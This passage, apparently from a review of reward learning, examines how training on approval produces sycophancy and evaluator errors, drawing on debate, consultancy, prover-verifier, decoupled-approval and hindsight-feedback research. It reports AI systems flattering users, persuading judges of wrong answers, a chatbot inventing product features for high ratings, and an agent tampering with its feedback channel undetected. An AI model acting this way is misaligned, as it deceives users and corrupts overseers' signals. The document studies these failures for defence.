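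OpenAI's two explanations show that it added a reward based on users' ratings, that the resulting model was more sycophantic, and that users' approval helped the model pass the final tests. They don't show how much of the change the new reward caused. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up reward, or the weight it gave that reward. The incident is therefore good evidence that user approval can fail to reveal sycophancy before a release, but weaker evidence that training on approval caused the sycophancy.

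### Whether preference training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training on a reward makes a policy agree more with users' false beliefs. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. When the penalty is strong, the rate of agreement changes by approximately

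(1/β) · Cov(*A*, *r*) = (1/β) · *p*(1 − *p*) · (*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *p* is the starting rate of agreement, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.2 raises agreement by about 4 points if the policy starts at 30%, but by only 0.4 points if it starts at 2%. If correcting replies earn more on average, agreement falls. Under a weaker penalty, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can reverse this.

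Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's false suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

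Measurements on whole models are mixed too. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies after the models had learned to imitate example answers, and again after preference training.

| Behaviour | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 53.4 → 48.0 |
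| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 |
| Validates the user too readily when giving advice | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but most of the sycophancy was present before this training. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by a further 11.7 points during RLVR, which follows preference training. However, Yang and colleagues note that much of the example data came from models that had already been through preference training. The study therefore can't rule out that the effects of human preferences entered through that data.

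Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. They had it answer factual questions and then objected to its answers, for instance by telling it to admit its mistake. It gave up 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% afterwards. The size of the effect appears to depend on the test, but in both studies preference training made OLMo 3 give way more often and Tülu 3 slightly less often.

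*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. When a question came with a wrong suggestion, even models trained only to predict text shifted towards it, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, these models mostly kept their answer. Every later version changed its answer more often, including versions trained only on example answers. According to Yao and colleagues, studies that measured the first behaviour found sycophancy before preference training, while studies that measured the second found that later training added it.

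None of these open models learned from the approval of its own users, so we can't infer from the results what such training would do. The increase that Blank and colleagues found may not involve an evaluator error. Much of it came from pairs in which a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 3 gave way only 0.6% of the time. Yet they found no example in the data of a model giving in to a mistaken user. The policy could therefore have picked up the large model's habit even if every preferred answer was the better one.

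### Whether approving flattery is a mistake

Suppose a policy lavishly praises a user's mediocre poem, and the user gives the reply a thumbs-up. If the designer wants an honest assessment, the thumbs-up is a false positive that the policy induced by flattering the user, but if the designer only wants the user to enjoy the conversation, it is a correct rating. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so by the company's standard, users' approval of sycophantic replies was misleading even when they sincerely liked them.

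A designer might instead want what the user would approve of with more information or more time to think. A rating is then wrong if the user would withdraw it under those conditions. Someone who thanks a chatbot for a ticket it never booked would surely withdraw the rating at the airport. That approval is a mistake by the user's own standard, like trust in a silent installation log. Someone who enjoys hearing their political views repeated may know exactly what the chatbot is doing and still like it. The therapy users are harder to classify because they want encouragement now but describe the habit as a problem.

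Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such conflicts in real use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them, and one wrote "it wasn't me". But most ratings had no such follow-up, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot. The conversations' topics may also explain part of the difference.

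A sincere rating can also mislead, because it covers the whole reply. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, warns that training on approval can blur the difference between emotional support and endorsement. A frightened user may give a reply a thumbs-up for its kindness, and training then also reinforces the part that confirmed the user's delusion.

When a user already holds a false belief and can't be talked out of it, the error is exogenous, like a wrong answer key. A policy normally can't tell which answer keys are wrong, but users often state their beliefs in the question, so the policy can learn to agree with them. That single rule earns approval on many questions, as the word "Certainly" did with the faulty arithmetic checker. If the policy instead talks the user into the false belief and then receives approval for it, the policy has induced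 the error.

Hired annotators can share a user's false belief, but they are less likely to hold it than the user is. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts than when independent annotators rate them.

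## Clear explanations of correct answers

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly and explains the answer so clearly that an evaluator who would have rejected a terse version accepts it. Presentation alone changed the verdict, which is also how a policy would induce an error, but this answer deserved to pass. Whether this is an induced error depends on what makes a verdict mistaken, and there are at least three defensible views on that.

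### Outcome, process and counterfactual

A clear explanation that helps a correct answer pass causes no error in the *outcome*, because the answer receives the right score. If the evaluator rejects 30% of correct answers with terse explanations and 15% of those with good ones, a policy that switches from terse to good explanations halves the false negative rate. Good teachers influence their students in the same way, and people don't usually call that manipulation. The main exception is overjustification, where the policy spends effort on explanation that would have been better spent on the task.

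An evaluator can reach a correct verdict through a faulty process, for example by accepting a correct proof because it sounds confident. The evaluator is then right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. This matters because training reinforces whatever led to the approval. If it was the confident tone, the policy will use the same tone on the next question, where its answer may be wrong.

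This view is hard to apply because it is hard to decide which cues are unrelated to correctness. Even a confident tone is useful evidence if the policy adopts it only when it is probably right. We also accept much of what experts tell us without following their reasoning, and it would be odd to call all those judgements defective. Evaluators also may not know what persuaded them.

On the *counterfactual* view, an evaluator's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right if the same manner of explaining would have won approval for a wrong answer. If it would not have, the evaluator was responding to something that depends on correctness, whether or not they could say what it was. This view keeps the concern about luck, but developers can apply it by measuring acceptance rates instead of determining what the evaluator was thinking.

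"The same manner" has to mean the same use of features that a policy can give any answer, such as length, tone, quotations and the number of steps shown, because no wrong answer has a valid proof. Showing every step exposes a flaw that simply asserting the conclusion would hide. The wrong answer also needs the best explanation the policy can write, because a clumsy one might fail for reasons other than the error in the answer.

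### Leniency and discernment

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study judgements, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose every answer gives the evaluator an impression of correctness, and these impressions follow one bell curve for correct answers and another, lower one for wrong answers. The evaluator accepts any answer whose impression is above some threshold. If both curves have the same width, the evaluator's *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

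d′ = *z*(share of correct answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower threshold raises both shares but leaves d′ unchanged.

In the invented example below, the evaluator accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when the explanations are terse. This gives d′ = 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.78. The other two rows show what might happen if the policy explained its answers more fully, in either a reassuring or a checkable style. The last two columns assume that 60% of the policy's answers are correct.

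| Explanation | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | Youden's *J* | Approval | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 58% | 28% |
| Reassuring | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.25 | 75% | 32% |
| Checkable | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | 0.60 | 61% | 16% |

Both fuller styles of explanation raise approval of correct answers by 15 points. The reassuring style makes the evaluator more lenient, so approval of wrong answers also rises and d′ barely changes. The checkable style makes the evaluator better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On the counterfactual view, only the reassuring style is suspect, even though both styles lead to the same verdicts on correct answers.

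Training on approval favours the reassuring style over the checkable one, which is the better of the two, because the reassuring style raises overall approval by 17 points and the checkable style by only 3. The whole difference comes from approval of wrong answers. Leniency also makes the evaluator's verdicts a weaker signal of correctness, with *J* falling from 0.30 to 0.25 even though d′ stays the same.

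### Why correct answers alone are not enough

Verdicts on correct answers can't distinguish the two styles, however large the sample, because evaluators accept 85% of correct answers in either style. A developer who collects verdicts only on answers known to be correct, perhaps hoping to avoid false positives, would therefore miss any difference in how often evaluators accept wrong answers. Fifty wrong answers in each style would usually be enough to tell an acceptance rate of 60% from one of 25%.

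The sample would still train the policy to use whichever style it contained. Suppose GRPO compares eight correct answers to one question, four with terse explanations and four with reassuring ones. The terse answers have an expected reward of 0.70 and the reassuring ones 0.85, so the reassuring answers score on average 0.075 above the group's mean and become more likely. Correctness doesn't affect this update, because all eight answers are correct. If the policy then uses the reassuring style on questions it gets wrong, evaluators will accept 60% of those answers instead of 40%, even though the training data contained no false positives.

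This problem probably grows as a policy improves, because when nearly all its answers to a question are correct, the evaluator has little except style to reward.

### One adviser arguing for one answer

Several experiments measure how often people accept right and wrong answers from the same kind of adviser. In a *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In most designs, the assigned answer is correct half the time.

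In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then gave them advice on five of the questions. In one experiment, some of the 420 students saw only a hint that named an answer, while others discussed the question with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes. In a later experiment, online participants talked to either GPT-5 or another person. The table covers questions where the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer, and its d′ values are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

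| Adviser | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 81% | 48% | 0.93 |
| Conversation with GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 |
| Conversation with a person | 65% | 33% | 0.83 |

A conversation with GPT-4.5 made people more willing to accept false answers than a bare hint did, but also much better at telling true answers from false ones. Explanations can therefore make evaluators both more lenient and more discerning. However, this comparison was exploratory, and each adviser was either always right or always wrong. On the first question, the conversations produced a gap of only 65% to 59%.

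Some of the discernment may also have come from GPT-4.5 conceding when it was wrong. Across all the experiments, language models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations but a true one only once in 1,467. Training on approval would discourage such concessions. GPT-5, which Jones and colleagues used only in the last experiment, made none in 702 conversations. People accepted more from it than from human advisers, and its d′ was about half theirs, but the two kinds of adviser did not differ statistically significantly in how much truth helped them.

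How well evaluators tell true corrections from false ones depends heavily on what they already know. From the pooled data, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident in their first answer would accept a true correction 83% of the time and a false one 82% of the time. For people who were 90% confident, the figures are 77% and 60%. A good explanation may therefore do little for the discernment of someone who knows almost nothing about the question, and people often consult a chatbot because they know so little.

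Language models used mathematics and general principles more often when arguing for the truth, but neither predicted whether they persuaded the participant. By contrast, an adviser that opened with flattery had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading the participant, after allowing for how the participant had begun the conversation. Nobody assigned flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, training on acceptance would reinforce flattery more than mathematics.

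Other studies of single advisers found less benefit. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were about as accurate after a consultancy as before it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy went from 61.4% before a consultancy to 60.0% after it. The advice tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

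*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also tested what happens when an adviser becomes more persuasive. The advisers could read a story from QuALITY, but the judges could not. Software marked which of the advisers' quotations appeared in the text. To make an adviser more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of an argument, sometimes 16 or more, and had another model pick the most convincing one. As the number of versions grew, advisers arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right answers, and the judging model became less accurate. One likely reason is that chatbots already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

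The human judges were right in 78% of consultancies. In 74% of the cases they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The adviser quoted genuine passages that seemed to support its case and left out the ones that refuted it.

A measurement of d′ can quickly go out of date. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, because the AI was bad at lying. These figures imply a d′ of about 1.8. In the human trials that Khan and colleagues reported three months later, advisers arguing for the wrong answer caused the low accuracy. A developer relying on the earlier figures could have wrongly concluded that explanations by language models made people discerning.

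Assigning a model a wrong answer to defend may also make the test too easy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judging models were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer on its own than when the researchers had assigned it. A model may argue better for an answer it chose, or the questions that mislead the consultant may also be harder for the judge.

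### Two advisers on opposite sides

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. The judge now compares two impressions instead of holding one against a threshold, so a style that makes both answers equally more acceptable has no effect on the choice. If the impressions are independent, the chance of choosing the correct answer is

Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. In the invented example, the judge would choose correctly 71% of the time if both debaters used terse or reassuring explanations, and 89% of the time if both used checkable ones. Debaters can also point out each other's mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

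In Khan and colleagues' experiment, when debaters faced an opponent, selecting more persuasive debaters made the judging model more accurate. Human judges were 88% accurate in debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. They were also less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

Much of this benefit depended on the quotations. A judging model was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote. The order was the same for consultancies. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least when the judge could not read the story.

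Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters can help too. It also describes a control, *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads separate cases for both answers, but neither adviser replies to the other. Comparing debate with double consultancy shows how much the replies contribute beyond letting the judge compare the two cases.

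Later studies mostly support debate for human judges. On the COVID-19 claims, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Carro and colleagues found a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, but the debate group started below chance and so had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Results varied widely when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

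Kenton and colleagues, whose policy learned to fool a weaker judge on maths problems, also trained a version in which one copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticized it. If the judge accepted the solution in six of eight votes, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones fell steadily during training without the critic, but stayed stable for much longer with it. Accuracy with the critic peaked at 74.7% and did not decline afterwards. The peak without the critic was 72.6%, and training on the answer key gave 77.3%.

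The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote ever longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented it from fully explaining subtle mistakes. They also tried, without a critic, to make the solutions clearer by requiring numbered steps. Accuracy then peaked lower than in the ordinary run and fell quickly, so a format that looks easy to check does not necessarily help the judge distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

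### Training explanations for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues trained for discernment directly, using two standards from the theory of interactive proofs. In their setup, the prover is the model that writes solutions. *Completeness* means the checker accepts a helpful prover's correct solutions, and *soundness* means it rejects wrong solutions, even ones a prover writes to fool it. These correspond to the two acceptance rates in d′, except that soundness concerns the most convincing wrong answers rather than typical ones.

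The training alternated between two steps. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions of school maths problems from wrong ones. Then a much larger model learned to write solutions for it in two roles, earning reward as the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and as the "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that did. Each new verifier also trained on the solutions that had fooled earlier ones, so a style that made wrong answers convincing gradually earned less reward.

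The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge. In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to check each solution, and they became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. Half of the solutions they saw were wrong, so accepting more solutions indiscriminately would not have raised their accuracy. By the end, they judged the solutions about as well as those from before training, although the prover now solved many more problems. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved even more.

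Those wrong solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes. In the flawed pilot study, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. The same training could therefore produce explanations that seem to help people spot the policy's honest mistakes but seem to mislead them when it deliberately argues for a wrong answer.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for being convincing. They stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and used the failures to train the next verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly in the pilot study. In the main method, the reward depended on correctness, which required an answer key for every training problem.

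The verifier could also succeed without checking the maths. In early rounds, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a very small model could tell them apart by surface features, and a verifier could learn to reject the sneaky prover's solutions from those features alone. Anyone comparing explanations of right and wrong answers faces the same risk, so the wrong explanations should not be recognizable by their style.

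In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a checker can follow it, without changing the answer. Training then adjusts only the explanation. A good translation should make a wrong answer easier to spot.

No finite experiment can establish soundness for human evaluators. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that soundness has to hold against every possible prover, and that people may make mistakes even when they follow a prescribed check. The rate at which people accept wrong answers in a test therefore applies only to the provers in that test, and a more deceptive prover could raise it.

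### Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

Models arguing without an opponent made less accurate claims when they were made more persuasive, although the debate results might suggest that a model becomes more truthful as it learns to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Further training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

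The methods worked by getting the models to use more information strategically. That is troubling because we also want good explanations to include plenty of relevant facts. But political opinions have no answer key, so the study can't show whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. False claims can also be used to support a true conclusion. The study does show that detailed, factual-sounding arguments can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate, so developers can't treat the amount of detail as evidence that an explanation is checkable.

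### Gaming and improvement

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar question about people who adapt to automated decisions. A student who knows how a college selects applicants might study harder or only learn tricks for the entrance test. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), by Miller, Milli and Hardt, calls a change in behavior *improvement* if it causes a better result on what the decision-maker cares about, and *gaming* if it changes only the prediction.

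To tell whether worked steps improve a policy's answers or only make them look better, a developer needs to know how accurate the policy would have been if it had behaved differently. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers with worked steps are correct, compared with 60% of those without. This correlation has two possible explanations. Writing out the steps may have helped the policy reach the right answer, which would be improvement. Or the policy may write steps mainly on easy questions, in which case rewarding steps would make its answers look better without making them more accurate. A developer could find out by requiring worked steps on randomly chosen questions and checking the answers against a key.

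Gaming is harder to distinguish from improvement when a policy changes only how it explains a fixed answer. Rewording can't make the answer more correct, so if correctness is the only goal, even the clearest explanation counts as gaming. If the designer also wants the evaluator to judge accurately, an explanation is an improvement when it makes the answer easier to check, but not when it only reassures the evaluator. The outcome and process views disagree partly about which of these goals a reward should serve.

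*Gaming Helps!* (2020) suggests that a decision-maker can use people's responses to learn which features really matter. By analogy, a developer could briefly train a policy towards one style of explanation, then test whether people judge its right and wrong answers more accurately. This test still needs questions with known answers and a causal assumption, such as that the style has the same effect on questions without an answer key.

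### Rewarding explanations

The outcome view is right about individual verdicts, since accepting a correct answer is not an evaluator error. But as a training rule, it allows rewarding any style that wins approval for correct answers, including the reassuring one. It also can't be applied unless someone knows whether the answer is correct, and a developer without that knowledge ends up rewarding approval itself.

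Under the process view, which is more cautious, developers would not reward approval that comes from tone or length. This is sensible where designers can identify and remove such cues, as when Khan and colleagues' debaters could only quote the story. Taken further, it could lead developers to stop rewarding explanations at all. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correctness, its solutions became almost unreadable.

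The counterfactual view gives the best basis for a reward because it concerns how a style affects acceptance when the policy is wrong. A developer would reward a style for how much it increases acceptance of correct answers minus how much it increases acceptance of wrong ones, rather than for acceptance itself. In the invented example, this difference is −0.05 for the reassuring style and +0.30 for the checkable one. The developer would have to repeat the measurement as the policy changed, using new wrong answers that the current policy had explained as well as it could.

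Such a reward may be hard to learn from. Kenton and colleagues used a similar one, rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic's reward rose only slowly, although the same model quickly became good at classifying solutions when trained to do so directly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A policy may therefore be able to identify the right answer and still struggle to learn an explanation that helps a weak evaluator recognize it.

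## Feedback designs that limit the policy's influence on its evaluator

Developers can change how they collect feedback so that the policy gains little or nothing by influencing its evaluator. If that works, induced errors should become rarer without anyone having to measure their rate. By contrast, correcting for known error rates, using a correct checker at some steps and modelling the evaluator's beliefs all leave the policy free to influence its evaluator.

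### The path from an answer to its reward

In RLHF, an answer affects its reward through the evaluator's belief about how good it is. The policy produces an answer and presents it in a certain way, and the evaluator reads the result, forms this belief, and bases the rating on it. Correctness affects the reward through the same belief, for instance when the evaluator checks a step and finds that it holds. Exogenous errors, such as mistyping the rating, also change the reward, but the answer doesn't cause them.

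Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such chains as *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, for its utility (here the reward) and for anything else that matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

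E[*U*(*X*_d)] ≠ E[*U*].

Here *U* is the utility, and *U*(*X*_d) is the utility if *X* took the value that *d* would have given it while the decision's other effects stayed the same. The evaluator in the earlier example accepts 20% of wrong answers in plain wording and 50% in confident wording. On a question that the policy can only get wrong, the best policy uses confident wording and earns 0.5 on average. If the evaluator held the belief that plain wording would have produced, the same answer would earn 0.2 on average. The two rewards differ, so the policy has an incentive to control the evaluator's belief.

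Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. A developer can therefore identify possible incentives from the diagram alone, but not their strength. The criterion doesn't cover side effects, so a policy may change someone's beliefs without having any incentive to do so.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system is then still rewarded for choosing suitable posts, but not for changing the user's opinions.

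Ratings are harder to fix this way because an answer can earn a good rating only through what the evaluator thinks of it. A post, by contrast, can suit a user whose opinions never change. Removing all of an answer's influence on the evaluator would give every answer the same reward, so a workable design has to remove only part of that influence.

### Why more ratings don't help

Collecting more ratings would be much simpler than changing the feedback design. It reduces random noise, because independent mistakes average out, but it doesn't correct an error that all the evaluators share.

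Suppose nine people judge each wrong answer independently, each with the acceptance rates above, and the majority decides. The majority accepts only 2% of the plainly worded wrong answers but 50% of the confident ones. Confident wording then adds 48 points to the chance of acceptance instead of 30, so voting increases the incentive to sound confident. If each person accepted 60% of the confident wrong answers, the majority would accept 73%. With the original rates, averaging the nine verdicts would keep the advantage of confident wording at 30 points but reduce the noise that obscures it during training.

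Language model judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. For *n* judges whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the effective number of votes is usually calculated as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would provide only 2.3 effective votes. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another study had more success, but neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

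### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the policy carries out from the action the evaluator judges. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently from the same distribution. It carries out the first, and the evaluator rates how much they approve of the second, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely based on that rating. Because training optimizes only the immediate approval at each step, the evaluator has to take long-term consequences into account when rating the query.

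Suppose a policy spends half its steps working and half tampering with the feedback channel. The evaluator's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score comes next. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 5. With decoupled approval, half of the queries about each action coincide with tampering, so queries about working score 3.5 on average and queries about tampering score 2.5. The difference is 1, the same as it would be without tampering.

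The proof works the same way. Let δ(*k*) be the true approval of query *k*, *c* the amount that tampering adds, and π the policy. The expected update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) · ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) · ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last factor is always zero, which leaves the update that honest feedback would give. Separating E[*c*] from the rest requires *c* to be the same for every query.

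Uesato and colleagues tested the design in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
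| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking one step ahead, and decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. Each result averages only a few runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test evaluators that make their own mistakes.

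The assumption about *c* is a serious problem for written answers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on queries about themselves. A confident answer does this because the evaluator has to read it to judge it. Decoupled approval would therefore not remove the effect of a confident tone or of flattery in the reply under review. It would remove the reward for flattery earlier in a conversation if that flattery put the user in a generous mood and raised all later ratings equally.

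The design might also stop an assistant from hiding its error messages. The evaluator would judge the proposed command before any log existed, so an empty log would earn no reward. But the evaluator would have to notice the `2>/dev/null` in the command and know what it does. Uesato and colleagues also warn that people may find it harder to judge actions that nobody carries out, since they have to imagine the results. They tested the design only in simulated worlds, and it appears that nobody has since tested the full method in language-model training.

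### Hindsight feedback

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the evaluator see what happened before giving a rating. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a chat is partly rating a prediction that the television will be a good buy, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. *RLHS* calls the value that the user expects after the chat the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is the same user's expected utility according to a *world model*, which predicts outcomes and does not need the chat as input.

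Their training loop has four steps. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything. A language model acting as the world model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then compares the chatbot's service with an alternative. Training on these preferences proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, while the user had to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper suitable one was available. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users and evaluators. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B after training with PPO, with ratings rescaled to the range −1 to 1.

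| When the evaluator gave feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings were nearly perfect, but most purchases were bad. Hindsight feedback lowered the ratings and raised true utility, even when a small, less accurate model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated users looking for restaurants or online courses.

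The paper also tests two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one of them trained on immediate feedback. Participants at first rated the two chatbots about equally, giving the immediate-feedback version 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After participants learned whether their purchase met the requirements, the immediate-feedback version's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers' choices to keep or return the product, was 64% with the immediate-feedback version and 23% with the other. This is the best evidence with real people for any of these designs, although the chatbots' replies came from a prepared set and the participants did not supply the training feedback.

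Hindsight can only correct for consequences that appear in time. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most

γ^(*N*+1) · (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the most a policy can earn is 10. The error is then at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

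The design deals well with hidden information if the outcome reveals what the policy hid. An evaluator who tries to start the program will discover that the installation failed, whatever the log shows. A confident tone also stops raising the rating when a wrong answer leads to a visibly bad result. Flattery is more likely to keep working, because a user may continue to enjoy it. In the simulated advice conversations described earlier, users who tried something harmful had a good experience, so hindsight would have reinforced the bad advice. On a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, the figure was 66.7% after hindsight training, compared with 68.5% before any fine-tuning and 70.0% after training on immediate feedback. The evaluator also remembers the conversation, so charm can still affect the rating directly.

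The feedback misses some bad outcomes. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have looked harmless. Simulated outcomes can also contain repeatable errors that the chatbot can exploit. If the world model always overrates one brand, the chatbot can earn reward by steering users to that brand. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, since the world model need not take the chatbot's text as input. But the chatbot can still exploit the error by influencing the user's decision, without changing the world model's prediction.

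Real outcomes avoid this weakness where they are available. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model predicts whether an event will happen using only information from before a cut-off date, and the reward depends on what did happen. The model's wording cannot change the outcome, although a language model may help to interpret the evidence about it. Few of the questions that people ask chatbots can be resolved this clearly.

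### Outcomes that the policy can arrange

A policy may be able to influence outcomes as well as the evaluator's beliefs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends feedback based on foresight instead of hindsight. An overseer approves each step according to how useful it seems for the future, without seeing its results, and training optimizes each step separately. The policy then gains nothing from a step that sets up a later exploit, unless that step also looks good to the overseer.

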